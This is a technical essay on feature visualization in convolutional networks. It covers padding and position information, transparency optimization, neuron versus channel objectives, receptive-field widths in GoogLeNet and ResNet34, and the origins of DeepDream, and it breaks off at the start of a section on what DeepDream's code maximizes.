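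In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze two networks trained on ImageNet and collected activations from five depths. They then trained one small convolutional layer, without padding, to turn these activations into the same picture for every input photograph, one that brightens from left to right. This is possible only if the activations contain information about horizontal position. The rank correlation between the output and the target was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for the much deeper ResNet-152. When the small layer received the photographs directly, the correlation was 0.01. On completely black images, the ResNet-152 correlation rose to 0.99, so the information did not come from the content of the photographs.

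For VGG16, the correlation rose with depth, from 0.10 with activations from the first block to 0.66 with those from the fifth. Removing the zero padding lowered the overall correlation from 0.74 to 0.38, but the network had learned its weights with padding in place, so the removal may have damaged its features in other ways. The experiment shows that a very simple layer can read out the information, but it does not prove that the classifier uses it.

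Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested whether a network would use location if it helped. One layer with a single 5 × 5 filter, followed by a ReLU and a maximum over all positions, learned to classify perfectly whether an image patch was at the top left or the bottom right. A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. A filter with its only weight on the right-hand neighbour outputs y[p] = x[p + 1], which shifts the row one place to the left. This removes a light pixel at the far left, giving a maximum of 0, but keeps one at the far right, giving a maximum of 1.

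A second experiment tested whether a network relied on location or content. The classes were "red block left of green" and "green block left of red", but in training one class always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. The table gives the accuracy of a four-layer network when the test images kept this arrangement and when they reversed it.

| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
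|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrapped around, as on the ring | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, so that every weight meets every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the two usual treatments, the network had learned almost nothing except location. The effect also reached far into the image. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two corners behind a black border of 128 pixels, and the center of a 224-pixel image is only 112 pixels from the edge. Networks trained specifically for this task worked with the widest borders, but filters trained only on ImageNet also did better than random ones.

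In *Mind the Pad*, the third of these papers, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) examined a detector that found a traffic light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly. They fed the network an input of zeros and averaged the activations in each layer. A border one position wide appeared in the second layer and had grown into pronounced lines by the eighth. Where a traffic light coincided with one of these lines, the detector gave it a score of 7 percent. Moving the scene up or down restored a high score. When they replaced the zero padding with mirrored values from the feature map, the network could detect lights in the former blind spot even without retraining. Retraining with mirrored values raised average precision from 49.6 to 57 percent at the usual overlap threshold.

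Alsallakh and colleagues also found that strides can make padding uneven. In ResNet and MobileNet classifiers with 224-pixel inputs, the filters in each downsampling layer cover the zeros at the top and left but don't reach those at the bottom and right. Inputs of 225 pixels avoid this, and retraining five classifiers at that size made their average filters more symmetrical and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. GoogLeNet has a similar mismatch, because pooling a grid from 112 entries per side down to 56 with three-wide windows requires 113 entries per side. The extra row and column go on one side, so its grid of neurons is not exactly centred on the image.

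Later papers disagree about which border treatment is to blame. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, concluded that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it. This is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table. The most likely explanation is that an unpadded network can still use location when that helps with the task, since a corner pixel enters only one output of a 3 × 3 filter and an interior pixel enters nine. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) found consistent position patterns under all commonly used padding schemes, not just zero padding.

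In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) compared each filter's activations along the image borders with its activations elsewhere, and counted the filters that respond to padding differently from ordinary edges in a photograph. They found 58 in GoogLeNet, or 1.7 percent of the filters larger than 1 × 1, and about 2 percent across three networks. Roughly three quarters of these filters responded to just one side of the image. Most other filters barely distinguished the border from the centre. The count depends on the threshold, and a slightly looser one raised the ResNet-50 total from 81 to 193. The count also includes only filters applied directly to the padding, so it misses those that pick up the border from an earlier layer, such as one shown in the paper.

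These experiments all measured activations or predictions rather than optimized images, so applying their results to neuron images is an inference. In mixed4a, neurons whose receptive fields fit inside the image are unaffected by the padding, so they should all give the same picture, apart from differences due to the random start and the stronger effect of rotation away from the centre. Near the edge, the picture is missing any part of the pattern that falls outside the image, where the padding supplies zeros instead. For the few channels that detect borders, a central neuron could be misleading, because its picture can't include the padding that the channel responds to. In deeper layers, where receptive fields are larger than the image, even the central neuron's receptive field includes padding.

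### Transparency optimization

An ordinary neuron image gives no indication of which pixels matter. A strong colour may be essential, or it may be a by-product of the waves in a region with almost no influence. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* addresses this by giving every pixel a fourth number, its opacity α, between 0 (transparent) and 1 (opaque). Before each step, the program lays the image over a background:

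shown pixel = α · image + (1 − α) · background.

The background is smooth random noise that changes at every step, so the image has to activate the neuron strongly whatever appears in the transparent areas. If the background were always black, a transparent pixel would be the same as a black one.

Without a penalty, the ascent would make the whole canvas opaque, because the program would then control the entire input. The method therefore multiplies the activation by 1 − mean(α), which penalizes opacity. Suppose the activation is positive and a quarter of the canvas is opaque. Making another 1 percent of the canvas opaque reduces the second factor from 0.75 to 0.74, so the objective increases only if the activation rises by more than about 1.4 percent. When three quarters of the canvas is already opaque, the required rise is 4.2 percent. Pixels outside the receptive field can't affect the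 activation, so making them opaque always lowers the objective. Pixels near the edge of the field rarely raise the activation enough to offset the penalty.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* points out that channel images need this less. Almost every pixel in a channel image lies near the centre of some neuron's receptive field, so the whole canvas fills with content that affects at least one neuron's activation.

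The outline still doesn't measure the receptive field exactly, because a different penalty on opacity would make it tighter or looser. It can also leave out context that increases the response only slightly, since the gain may be smaller than the penalty. Using real images or different kinds of noise as the random backgrounds made no meaningful difference to the result. The later method in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) also produces partly transparent images, but it derives the opacity from attribution, which estimates how much each pixel influences the response.

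## One channel summed over all positions

The neuron objective requires choosing a position, and different positions can give different pictures. The channel objective removes this choice by summing the activations of all the neurons in a channel. This usually produces tiling, where one pattern repeats across the image. On the ring, repetition raised the total even though the copies had to share a fixed amount of brightness. The 2017 recipe has no such shared limit, so a new copy weakens the existing ones only if it overlaps them.

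### How the copies form

All the neurons in a channel share their weights, so a pattern that activates one of them would activate any other about as strongly if it moved to the corresponding place. Gradient ascent raises all their activations at once. At pixel q, the gradient of the channel sum is

G[q] = Σ ∂y[p]/∂x[q],

where p runs over all the neurons whose receptive fields contain q. If the fields are 59 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart, a pixel away from the borders lies in 14 or 15 of them along each axis. Its gradient then combines contributions from about 15 × 15 = 225 neurons. In mixed4a the number is between about 7 × 7 and 11 × 11, depending on the filter.

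The pixel is at a different position in each of these receptive fields, so making it lighter may raise one activation and lower the next. Optimization changes the pixel according to the sum of these effects. On the ring before the ReLU, the contributions were −1, 2 and −1, which cancelled everywhere. In a deep network they rarely cancel, because the image determines which ReLUs in the earlier layers are active, so the gradients differ from place to place.

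This requires the positions to differ at the start, however. Suppose the canvas starts out uniformly grey and wraps around at the borders. All the neurons in a mixed4a channel then have the same activation, and the gradient repeats every 16 pixels. After one step the image also repeats every 16 pixels, and so does the next gradient. The ascent can therefore only produce a pattern with a 16-pixel period, although the receptive fields in this layer are at least 107 pixels wide.

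Random noise breaks the symmetry because in some places it happens to activate earlier neurons that respond to part of the channel's pattern, such as an edge at the right angle. The gradient passes through these neurons and strengthens that part of the image, which activates more of them. So copies of the pattern tend to grow where the noise already contained a faint trace of it.

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, give a small example in which the starting noise determines the final image. Each pixel x lies between −1 (black) and 1 (white) and contributes L(x) + L(−px) to the objective. L is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope s instead of setting them to zero. With p = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a white pixel contributes 0.98 and a black one only 0.1, so the best image is entirely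 white. But when x is negative, the objective increases as the pixel gets darker. Gradient ascent therefore turns pixels that start below zero black and the rest white, producing a mosaic with the same layout as the starting noise.

Positions near the image border can also differ from the rest. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) visualized channels of a network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell, and noticed that structures in the images seemed to form from the outside in. Padding could explain this, because it gives neurons near the border different gradients from the others, even on a uniform image.

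### How closely the copies can pack

Once a copy has formed, it affects the neurons around it. On the ring, the outputs around a single copy of the edge filter were negative one place away and slightly positive two places away. A second copy right next to the first would therefore weaken both, while copies two places apart slightly strengthen each other. For any first-layer filter w, the output at distance d from a copy is proportional to

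r(d) = Σ w[a] · w[a + d],

which measures how well the filter matches a shifted version of itself. Copies can overlap where r is positive and interfere where it is negative.

Deeper layers have no fixed formula like this, but a researcher could make a similar measurement by feeding a finished neuron image into the network and looking at the channel's whole feature map. Positive values near the central neuron would indicate where the pattern can continue, and negative values where another copy would interfere with it.

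Neighbouring copies that fit together can merge into a continuous pattern. A channel that responds to a short curve might produce long wavy lines, because the end of one curve can also be the start of the next. No neuron in the channel requires a line that long to activate, and most of the line may lie outside any one neuron's effective receptive field. A repeated pattern does not necessarily mean that the channel detects a texture.

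### Summing over a small window

An objective can also sum over a few neighbouring neurons, a middle option between one neuron and the whole channel. On the ring, one pattern turns into several as this window grows. The window's sum after the ReLU equals the largest pre-ReLU sum over any subset of its neurons. We can therefore find the best image by adding up the shifted filters for each subset and keeping the longest result, whose length is the score.

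| Neurons in the window | Best image, before rescaling to strength 1 | Light pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 2, −1 | 1 | 2.45 |
| 3 | −1, 2, −2, 2, −1 | 2 | 3.74 |
| 5 | −1, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −1 | 3 | 4.69 |
| 8 (the whole ring) | 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2 | 4 | 5.66 |

With three neurons, the best image contains two copies of the filter that share a dark pixel, and the middle neuron is inactive. The outermost dark pixels have the same ratio to the bright pixels as in the filter, −1 to 2, while the shared pixel is twice as dark. On the whole ring, every dark pixel is shared, so all of them are twice as dark.

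If the channel is summed before the ReLU instead, three neighbouring filters add up to −1, 1, 0, 1, −1, as they did with one-pixel jitter, and four add up to −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1. The inner weights cancel, so the image shows only where the window begins and ends. The cancellation is complete only in a single linear layer, but strong features at the edge of a window may be artefacts in deeper layers too.

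Lucent's localgroup_weight objective takes a position, the width and height of a window (both 1 by default) and a weight for each channel. If only one channel has a non-zero weight, a 1 × 1 window gives the neuron objective, and a window as large as the feature map gives the channel objective. In mixed4a, the neurons in a 3 × 3 window together cover a patch between 139 and 203 pixels wide, but their centres are at most 32 pixels apart along each axis. Fur could repeat many times in such a patch, but a dog's head would probably appear only once, and its position could vary somewhat, much as it would for a single neuron with strong jitter.

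Restricting the pixels instead of the neurons can also confine the copies. The notebook *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes* multiplies each channel's gradient by a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. One example divides a canvas of 300 × 400 pixels into three horizontal bands and assigns each band to a different channel. The objective still includes every neuron in all three channels, so a neuron whose receptive field crosses the boundary between two bands can affect the pixels in its own channel's band even when the rest of its receptive field contains the other channel's pattern.

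### Canvas size

Convolutional layers accept images of any size, so the user can choose the image size. In mixed4a, a 128 × 128 pixel image gives a feature map of 8 × 8 = 64 neurons. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 neurons, and a 448 × 448 image gives 784. The receptive fields stay the same width in pixels, so the copies of the pattern stay about the same size and their number grows roughly in proportion to the image's area.

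On the ring, the copies also became fainter as their number grew. With 32 pixels instead of 8, the alternating image has 16 light pixels instead of 4, but each is half as strong because the total strength is still 1. Software such as Lucent limits each pixel's range separately, so its copies need not fade on a larger canvas.

A small canvas can hide the repetition. The widest receptive fields in mixed4a are 171 pixels across, which is wider than a 128-pixel canvas. If the pattern takes up most of such a field, only one copy may fit, and the channel image can look like a neuron image. Counting the copies in a picture therefore tells you little about the channel unless you know the canvas size.

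Some programs change the image size during optimization. One example is Alexander Mordvintsev's notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, which izgzhen copied to GitHub in 2018. By default, it takes ten steps on a 224-pixel canvas, then twice enlarges the image by a factor of 1.4 and takes ten more steps. The final image is 438 pixels wide. Patterns from the first round end up almost twice their original size, while later rounds add new detail at the normal scale. A pattern that appears at several sizes in such an image therefore doesn't show that the channel responds to it at all those sizes.

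For wallpaper-sized images, the same notebook calculates the gradient in blocks of 512 × 512 pixels to save memory. This works because a pixel's gradient depends only on nearby neurons. But neurons whose receptive fields cross a block boundary get incomplete input, so the notebook shifts the image randomly before each step to prevent visible seams.

### Sum or mean

For a full-size image in mixed4a, using the sum instead of the mean makes the objective and its gradient 196 times as large. Under plain gradient ascent, a step size of 0.05 with the sum has the same effect as one of 9.8 with the mean. Adam removes nearly all of this difference, as does Mordvintsev's program, which divides the gradient by its standard deviation before each step. The text of his notebook describes the objective as a sum, but the code calculates a mean. The images come out the same either way.

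The scale matters when the program adds or subtracts something else. If R is a penalty with weight λ and N is the number of neurons, then

sum − λR = N · (mean − (λ/N) · R).

Replacing the mean with the sum without changing λ therefore makes the penalty N times weaker relative to the activations. In one Lucid notebook, the objective for channel 9 of mixed5a is the channel's mean activation minus 100 times a term that measures how similar four images optimized together are. On the notebook's 128-pixel canvas, a mixed5a channel has 4 × 4 = 16 neurons, so a sum would need a weight of 1,600 to keep the same balance. On a 224-pixel canvas, where the channel has 7 × 7 = 49 neurons, the weight would have to be 4,900.

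A channel sum can be more convenient than a mean when the penalty also grows with the canvas. *SALVE* subtracts two penalties from the activation of a feature: the sum of the squared pixel values, and total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. If a canvas has four times the area and similar content, the sum of squares is about four times as large. A channel sum would grow along with the penalty, but a channel mean would stay about the same, so the penalty would become stronger relative to the mean. Multiplying the objective by a penalty factor, as in transparency optimization, avoids this problem.

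### Before or after the ReLU

Mordvintsev's notebook takes activations from before the ReLU so that features that start out negative still have a gradient, according to a comment in the code. When a channel is summed after the ReLU, optimization gets stuck at the start only if all the channel's neurons are inactive, but each inactive neuron still contributes nothing to the gradient.

Linse and colleagues illustrate this with the function Σ ReLU(x), summed over all the pixels of an image. It is the same as a channel objective for a filter one pixel wide with a weight of 1. A white image maximizes the function, but gradient ascent never changes the pixels that start below zero. Without the ReLU, every pixel would become white.

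If the channel is measured before the ReLU, negative activations lower the total. Suppose one image activates 20 of a channel's 196 neurons at 100 and leaves the other 176 at −15, while a second image activates all 196 at 5. Before the ReLU, the totals are −640 and 980, so the second image scores higher. After the ReLU, they are 2,000 and 980, so the first image, with its strong, separate copies, scores higher. Optimizing before the ReLU should therefore probably fill the gaps between copies more evenly, even if the individual copies are weaker.

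The negative values need not be a serious obstacle in practice. Lucid's tutorial measures channel 476 of mixed4a before the ReLU, and the mean still reaches about 1,151 with the default settings.

If the activations come from after the ReLU, software can help the ascent start. The PyTorch visualization library visual reimplements Lucid's redirected ReLU, which is active for the first 16 steps. When the ordinary gradient at a ReLU is zero for the whole image, this method lets through the parts of the gradient that would push inactive neurons upwards. Once one neuron in the target channel is active, the ordinary gradient at that ReLU is no longer zero, so the method stops helping the remaining inactive neurons. It can restart a stalled run, but it does not give every position an equal chance of a copy.

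Optimization can stall. In an example from Lucent's documentation, visualizing the same channel without random transformations produces a plain grey image, and stronger starting noise fixes this. The documentation suggests that the optimizer could not find a better image nearby. One possible reason is that the weak noise activated none of the channel's neurons, since the example uses a PyTorch version of GoogLeNet in which this layer's output comes after the ReLU.

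Taking the target from before its own ReLU still leaves all the earlier ReLUs in place. Linse and colleagues tested how much these matter by using leaky ReLUs for the gradient only, while the network calculated its activations as usual. They maximized class outputs of ResNet-18, which have no ReLU after them. With no restraints on the image, the average activation after 500 steps was about 330 with leaky ReLUs, compared with 300 with ordinary ones. With slight blurring and rotation, it was about 130 compared with 100. Leaky ReLUs can also introduce misleading content. With a slope of 0.3, far above the best range, the image for "poncho" contained something like animal faces.

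### Why the channel became the default

*Feature Visualization* prefers the channel objective without arguing for it, but the practical advantages are clear. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes* counts 7,548 channels in GoogLeNet's convolutional layers, and one picture per channel makes a large but manageable gallery. One picture per neuron would take about 3.2 million pictures for a 224-pixel image, because each channel has a neuron at every position in its layer's grid.

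The channel objective also requires fewer decisions from the user, who doesn't have to choose a position. Jitter changes the sum only slightly, and at least a few of the many neurons usually have a useful gradient. The whole canvas contributes to the objective, so no large area is left as noise.

Software then made the channel objective the easiest option. The first example in Lucid's tutorial specifies only a layer and a number, and Lucent turns any text of the form "layer:n" into a channel objective. Users have to request a single neuron explicitly. Many published pictures may therefore show channels only because users kept the default.

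Webb and colleagues go further and claim that optimizing a combination of neurons, such as a whole channel, is "far more informative" than optimizing a single neuron. They treat each channel as a slice of a "complex image", with each slice representing one aspect of the cell across two-dimensional space. They show images only of channels and weighted combinations of channels, so their claim rests on this reasoning and not on a comparison with images of single neurons. The claim is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a filter detects at any position. But the same filter is applied at every position, so summing over the 196 positions in a mixed4a channel doesn't provide 196 independent pieces of information about it.

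### What the sum leaves out

Swapping the activations at two positions doesn't change the channel sum, so the objective doesn't favor a pattern at the top of the image over one at the bottom, even if the network's later layers treat the two differently. The arrangement of the copies depends mostly on the starting noise and how well the copies fit together. Two eyes side by side in a channel image might be one pattern that includes both eyes or two copies of a pattern with one eye.

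The image also doesn't show how many copies are necessary. A photograph with a single ear might activate one mixed4a neuron at 100 and leave the rest at zero, for a mean of 0.51. An image full of ears could have a mean close to 100 without activating any neuron more strongly than the photograph does. To check whether one copy is enough, a researcher could cut one out of the image, place it on a grey background and measure the highest activation in the channel.

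Webb and colleagues recover some of the lost information about position. They found it hard to tell which parts of a channel image belonged to the feature and which were by-products of the optimization. Their solution, activation filtering, feeds the finished image back into the network, enlarges the target channel's feature map to the size of the image, and uses it to darken regions with low activation. To check the result, they run the filtered image through the network again. If the feature map is nearly the same as before, the filter has probably kept what the channel responds to.

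Almost every pixel can affect some neuron in the channel, but gradient ascent may still leave gaps where the channel is barely active. The feature map shows any such gaps, which complicates the claim in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* that channel images don't need a separate indication of which areas matter. The map cannot distinguish a recognizable pattern from fine noise that activates the channel just as strongly. It also has only one value per neuron, or one for every 16 × 16 pixels in mixed4a.

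## Neuron and channel images compared from shallow to deep layers

The neuron image and the channel image of one channel differ most when the receptive field is much smaller than the canvas. With an 11-pixel field on a 224-pixel canvas, the neuron image shows the pattern in one tiny patch, while the channel image can fit about 20 copies of it in each row. Once the field is wider than the canvas, a single neuron can also shape almost the whole image. In most image networks, the field is small in shallow layers and widens with depth until it exceeds the canvas.

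### Calculating the width of the field

The calculation follows two numbers through the network. One is r, the width of the receptive field in pixels. The other is j, the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the current grid. Both start at 1, for a single pixel. A layer with filters k entries wide and a stride of s changes them as follows:

r → r + (k − 1) · j

j → j · s

A filter that covers k positions widens the receptive field by k − 1 steps of j pixels each. A layer's stride doesn't widen its own field, but a stride above 1 increases the number of pixels each later filter adds. Pooling windows follow the same rule as filters, and ReLUs change neither the field size nor j.

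ResNet34, an image classifier with skip connections, begins with 7 × 7 filters at stride 2, so its receptive field is r = 1 + 6 · 1 = 7 pixels wide and j = 2. Max-pooling with 3 × 3 windows at stride 2 gives r = 7 + 2 · 2 = 11 and j = 4. The next six convolutions have 3 × 3 filters at stride 1, and each adds 2 · 4 = 8 pixels to r. Counting the 7 × 7 layer as the first convolution, the receptive field is 27 pixels wide at the third convolution and 59 at the seventh. It passes 224 pixels at the 17th of the network's 33 main convolutions and reaches 899 at the last.

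Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve the recursion as a single sum:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

They also cover networks whose paths split and rejoin. If all the paths are centred on the same place, the receptive field is as wide as that of the widest path. Their list of final widths runs from 195 pixels for AlexNet to 3,039 for Inception-ResNet v2. It leaves out the original GoogLeNet, but readers can calculate its widths from the filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues published.

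From layer 3a onwards, GoogLeNet applies filters of different sizes side by side. In the table, the smaller width is for channels with 1 × 1 filters and the larger is for channels with 5 × 5 filters. The last column gives examples from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which has a picture of each of the 5,488 channels in these nine layers.

| Layer | Neurons per channel (224-pixel canvas) | Field width in pixels | What the channels respond to |
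|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 784 | 27–59 | Simple textures |
| 3b | 784 | 59–91 | More complex textures |
| 4a | 196 | 107–171 | Bookshelves, dog eyes, birds |
| 4b | 196 | 171–235 | Billiard balls, trees, architecture |
| 4c | 196 | 235–299 | Wheels, houses, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | 196 | 299–363 | Dog snouts, snake heads, primates |
| 4e | 196 | 363–427 | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | 49 | 459–587 | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
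| 5b | 49 | 587–715 | Often no clear subject |

The layer at which a neuron's receptive field becomes larger than the canvas depends on the canvas size. At 224 pixels, this happens in 4b for the widest filters. At 128 pixels it happens in 4a, and at 448 pixels not until 5a.

### Textures and parts of objects in GoogLeNet

According to the appendix, each neuron in layer 3a covers a small region, so the channel image is a tiling of such regions. A neuron image in this layer could fill at most 7 percent of a 224-pixel canvas. The textures in layer 3b are more complex but still local, and a neuron image there could fill at most 17 percent of the canvas.

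The appendix reports a significant increase in complexity at 4a, where parts of objects begin to appear. The widest receptive field also grows most in relative terms at this layer, from 91 to 171 pixels. The pooling step before 4a doubles the spacing between neurons to 16 pixels, so a 5 × 5 filter adds 64 pixels instead of 32. A dog's eye with some of the surrounding face fits more easily into the larger field. This suggests that field size contributes to the complexity, but 4a also has another round of learned filters to combine what the earlier layers detected, and the pictures don't show how much each contributes.

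Context becomes more visible in layer 4b, where one channel responds to trees in front of sky and ground. A neuron can detect this arrangement only if its receptive field covers all three. A channel image can contain several such scenes, but they start to interfere with each other.

### The advice to switch objectives at 4c

The appendix first recommends the neuron objective at 4c, where it says things are now complex enough that looking at this objective instead of the channel objective "can often help". It doesn't explain further, but the size of the receptive field may be the reason.

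In 3a, a copy of the pattern 60 pixels to the right lies outside the original neuron's field and has no effect on its activation. In 4c, the fields are wider than the canvas, so any two copies can interfere. The channel objective still adds up 196 neurons that respond to the same pattern at slightly different places. This causes little trouble for a texture such as fur, which looks much the same when shifted by 16 pixels. A dog on a leash is harder to repeat, because one dog's leash may have to cross the place where another dog's head should be. The ascent may then settle on fragments of several dogs, whereas the neuron objective lets one dog use the whole canvas.

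The crowding is probably less severe than these widths suggest, because effective receptive fields are narrower. In the street-scene network that Luo and colleagues trained, the effective field was about 30 percent as wide as the full field. At the same ratio, the widest fields in 4c would be effectively about 90 pixels wide, and two copies would fit side by side on the canvas. The ratio may be different in GoogLeNet, and it probably varies from channel to channel. So it makes sense that the appendix says the neuron objective often helps in 4c, rather than always.

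### Where size stops explaining the pictures

In 4d, some channels begin to respond to several unrelated things. The widest receptive field is only about a fifth wider than in 4c, and a wider field wouldn't explain why a channel combines unrelated subjects. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of channel 55 in 4e, which responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Other combinations in 4e make more visual sense. One channel responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, which have similar shapes, and the turtle shell channel also responds to fretted instruments.

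Switching to the neuron objective doesn't solve this problem. The central neuron has the same filter as the rest of the channel, so it can also respond to cats and cars. Its image might show only a cat, which would be clearer than a mixture but leave out half of what the channel responds to. For these layers, the appendix recommends looking at photographs that activate the channel and at sets of images optimized to differ from one another.

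Layer 4e also has texture detectors, such as those for ice cream, bread and cauliflower, even though its receptive fields are at least 363 pixels wide. The width of the receptive field sets only the maximum size of a pattern, so a channel that responds to a small texture can produce tiled images at any depth, with either objective.

In 5a and 5b, every neuron's receptive field covers the entire 224-pixel canvas, even in the corners of the grid. The appendix describes 5a as harder to interpret than earlier layers, although its channels still tend to have specific subjects. It calls most images in 5b "nonsensical collages" and says that the layer's channels no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas.

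In both layers, the channel objective sums 49 neurons that all depend on the same pixels. Crowding could therefore contribute to these collages, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the layers, since the subjects in 5a are still specific.

A larger canvas would help separate the explanations. At 937 pixels, the widest fields in 5b would take up the same share of the canvas as those in 4a do at 224 pixels. If the collages then separated into recognizable objects, crowding would be a good explanation. If a single neuron's image was still a collage, the channel itself would probably be responding to a mixture. The larger canvas would also move the central neuron's field away from the padding, which could itself change the image.

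### Both objectives on one ResNet34 channel

The appendix recommends the neuron objective at 4c but doesn't show neuron and channel images side by side. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020) made both for the same channel in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*. They trained ResNet34 on ImageNet and visualized channel 18 after the max-pooling layer and at the third and seventh convolutions. The neuron objective maximized the central neuron of the feature map, and the channel objective maximized the channel's mean. Both optimizations started from an image of zeros and ran for 31 steps with Adam.

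In this part of ResNet34, skip connections repeatedly add each channel's earlier activations to its later ones. Kobayashi and Shouno found that channel 18 kept similar characteristics from layer to layer, and they attributed this to the skip connections. Channels with the same number in different layers normally have no particular connection, so comparing them would tell us little. Here, the comparison comes closer than most to enlarging the receptive field while keeping the feature the same.

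| Depth | Field width in pixels | Share of a 224 × 224 canvas | Fields that fit side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling layer | 11 | 0.2% | 20 |
| Third convolution | 27 | 1.5% | 8 |
| Seventh convolution | 59 | 6.9% | 3 |

To check the neuron images against real photographs, Kobayashi and Shouno averaged the patches of ImageNet validation images that positively activated each neuron, with each patch cropped to the neuron's receptive field. The neuron images resembled these averages. In deeper layers, the averages showed only broad tendencies, while the optimized images showed more detail.

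In shallow layers, a neuron's best image should somewhat resemble the average of the patches that activate it. Suppose a neuron applies one linear filter, and the patches consist of independent, normally distributed random pixels. The average of all the patches with a positive response is then proportional to the filter. For the edge filter on the ring, that average would be a multiple of (−1, 2, −1), which is also the neuron's best image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so an average of real patches emphasizes broad shapes and blurs fine detail. This fits what Kobayashi and Shouno saw, but agreement near the input is therefore weak evidence about neurons in deep layers, whose responses are far from linear.

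Averaging patches can also blur together the different things a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, an optimized image wouldn't be more accurate for resembling a blend of the two. Thirteen channels in ResNet34's first max-pooling layer have no average patch because they output zero for every validation image.

Kobayashi and Shouno thought the channel images looked better than the neuron images but found that they varied with the experimental conditions, though they don't say which ones mattered. The blank starting image may be part of the reason. As on the uniformly grey canvas in mixed4a, the pattern can at first only repeat at the spacing of the neurons, which is 4 pixels here. This changes as differences spread inwards from the padded borders, so the final layout may depend on details such as the number of steps. The neuron objective avoids this problem because it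 singles out one position from the start.

But the evidence is thin. The comparison has only six optimized images of one channel, with no measure of how closely the neuron images matched the averages or how much the channel images varied. It also stops at a receptive field of 59 pixels, the same as the widest in GoogLeNet's 3a. It supports the contrast between a small pattern and a tiled canvas, but it can't test the appendix's advice about 4c, because the fields there are four to five times as wide.

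### Later comparisons

There are still few systematic comparisons. Lucent's documentation includes a prediction of how the two kinds of image will differ, but has a "TODO" where the images should be. Youngjin Shin's interactive playground reproduces the technique from *Feature Visualization* for more than 1,500 GoogLeNet units, with separate "Channel" and "Node" views. It is useful for browsing but has no scores.

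The most informative later experiment is in *Feature Visualization I*, an undated page on a personal research blog. It builds up a channel image one neuron at a time in mixed_6b, a middle layer of the newer network InceptionV3. The layer's feature map has 17 × 17 neurons. The objective starts with the top-left neuron alone and adds the others in reading order until it covers all 289. The random seed stays the same throughout.

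In channel 654, which produces rope-like shapes, optimizing a single neuron changes only a small area around its position. But adding neurons at the bottom right also changes the ropes near the top left, and according to the page, the reason is unclear. A plausible explanation is that the neurons' receptive fields overlap. Adding a neuron changes the pixels near it, which alters the activations and gradients of its neighbours. Those gradients change pixels further away, and over many steps the effect can spread across the canvas. A channel image therefore differs from a set of separate neuron images placed side by side.

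In channel 415 of the same layer, by contrast, a single neuron affects a much wider area and produces several patterns at once. *Feature Visualization I* suggests that the layer's parallel branches cause the difference in width, and the recursion supports this. In the PyTorch version of InceptionV3, channel 415 belongs to the branch with the longest filters and has a field 351 pixels wide, while channel 654 belongs to the pooling branch and has a field of 191 pixels. The canvas is 299 pixels wide, so only channel 415's field is wider than the canvas, even though both channels are in the same layer. Depth alone therefore does not reliably predict which objective will give the clearer picture.

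The page also reports jumbled channel images in the final layers of GoogLeNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50. ResNet50 has no parallel filters of different sizes, so Inception-style layers can't be the only cause. In all three networks, the receptive fields in the final layers are wider than the usual canvas, which is consistent with crowding. But the page shows no single-neuron images for these layers, so it doesn't rule out that the channels themselves respond to mixtures.

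*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) adds channel images from other networks. In MobileNet, a small network for phones, they found edges and fine textures in convolutions 1 to 3, honeycombs and grids in 5 to 8, and fur, eyes and animal-like forms in 9 to 12. The recursion gives these groups receptive fields of 7 to 19, 43 to 123 and 155 to 251 pixels, in order. Patterns still repeated in the deep group, where the widest fields exceed MobileNet's usual 224-pixel input. Either the effective receptive fields are much narrower or some deep channels still respond to small patterns.

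Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the repetitive tiling may help the network recognize objects in different poses and at different sizes. But a channel objective rewards repetition even if the network has no such ability. To support their suggestion, they would have to give the network an image with a single copy of the channel's pattern, rotate or resize the pattern, and measure whether the channel's activation stays high.

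## The norm of a whole layer and DeepDream

With a neuron or channel objective, the user decides in advance which feature to amplify. In *Inceptionism*, a June post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) instead fed a photograph into a trained classifier, picked a layer and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already responded to. If a cloud looked a little like a bird, the change made it look more like one. The layer then responded more strongly, so the next change went further, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky.

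Two weeks later the same three engineers released their code, and the title of the announcement, *DeepDream* (2015), became the usual name for the method. The code is a short notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. Google archived its *deepdream* repository in December 2023, but the notebook is still online there.

### What the code maximizes

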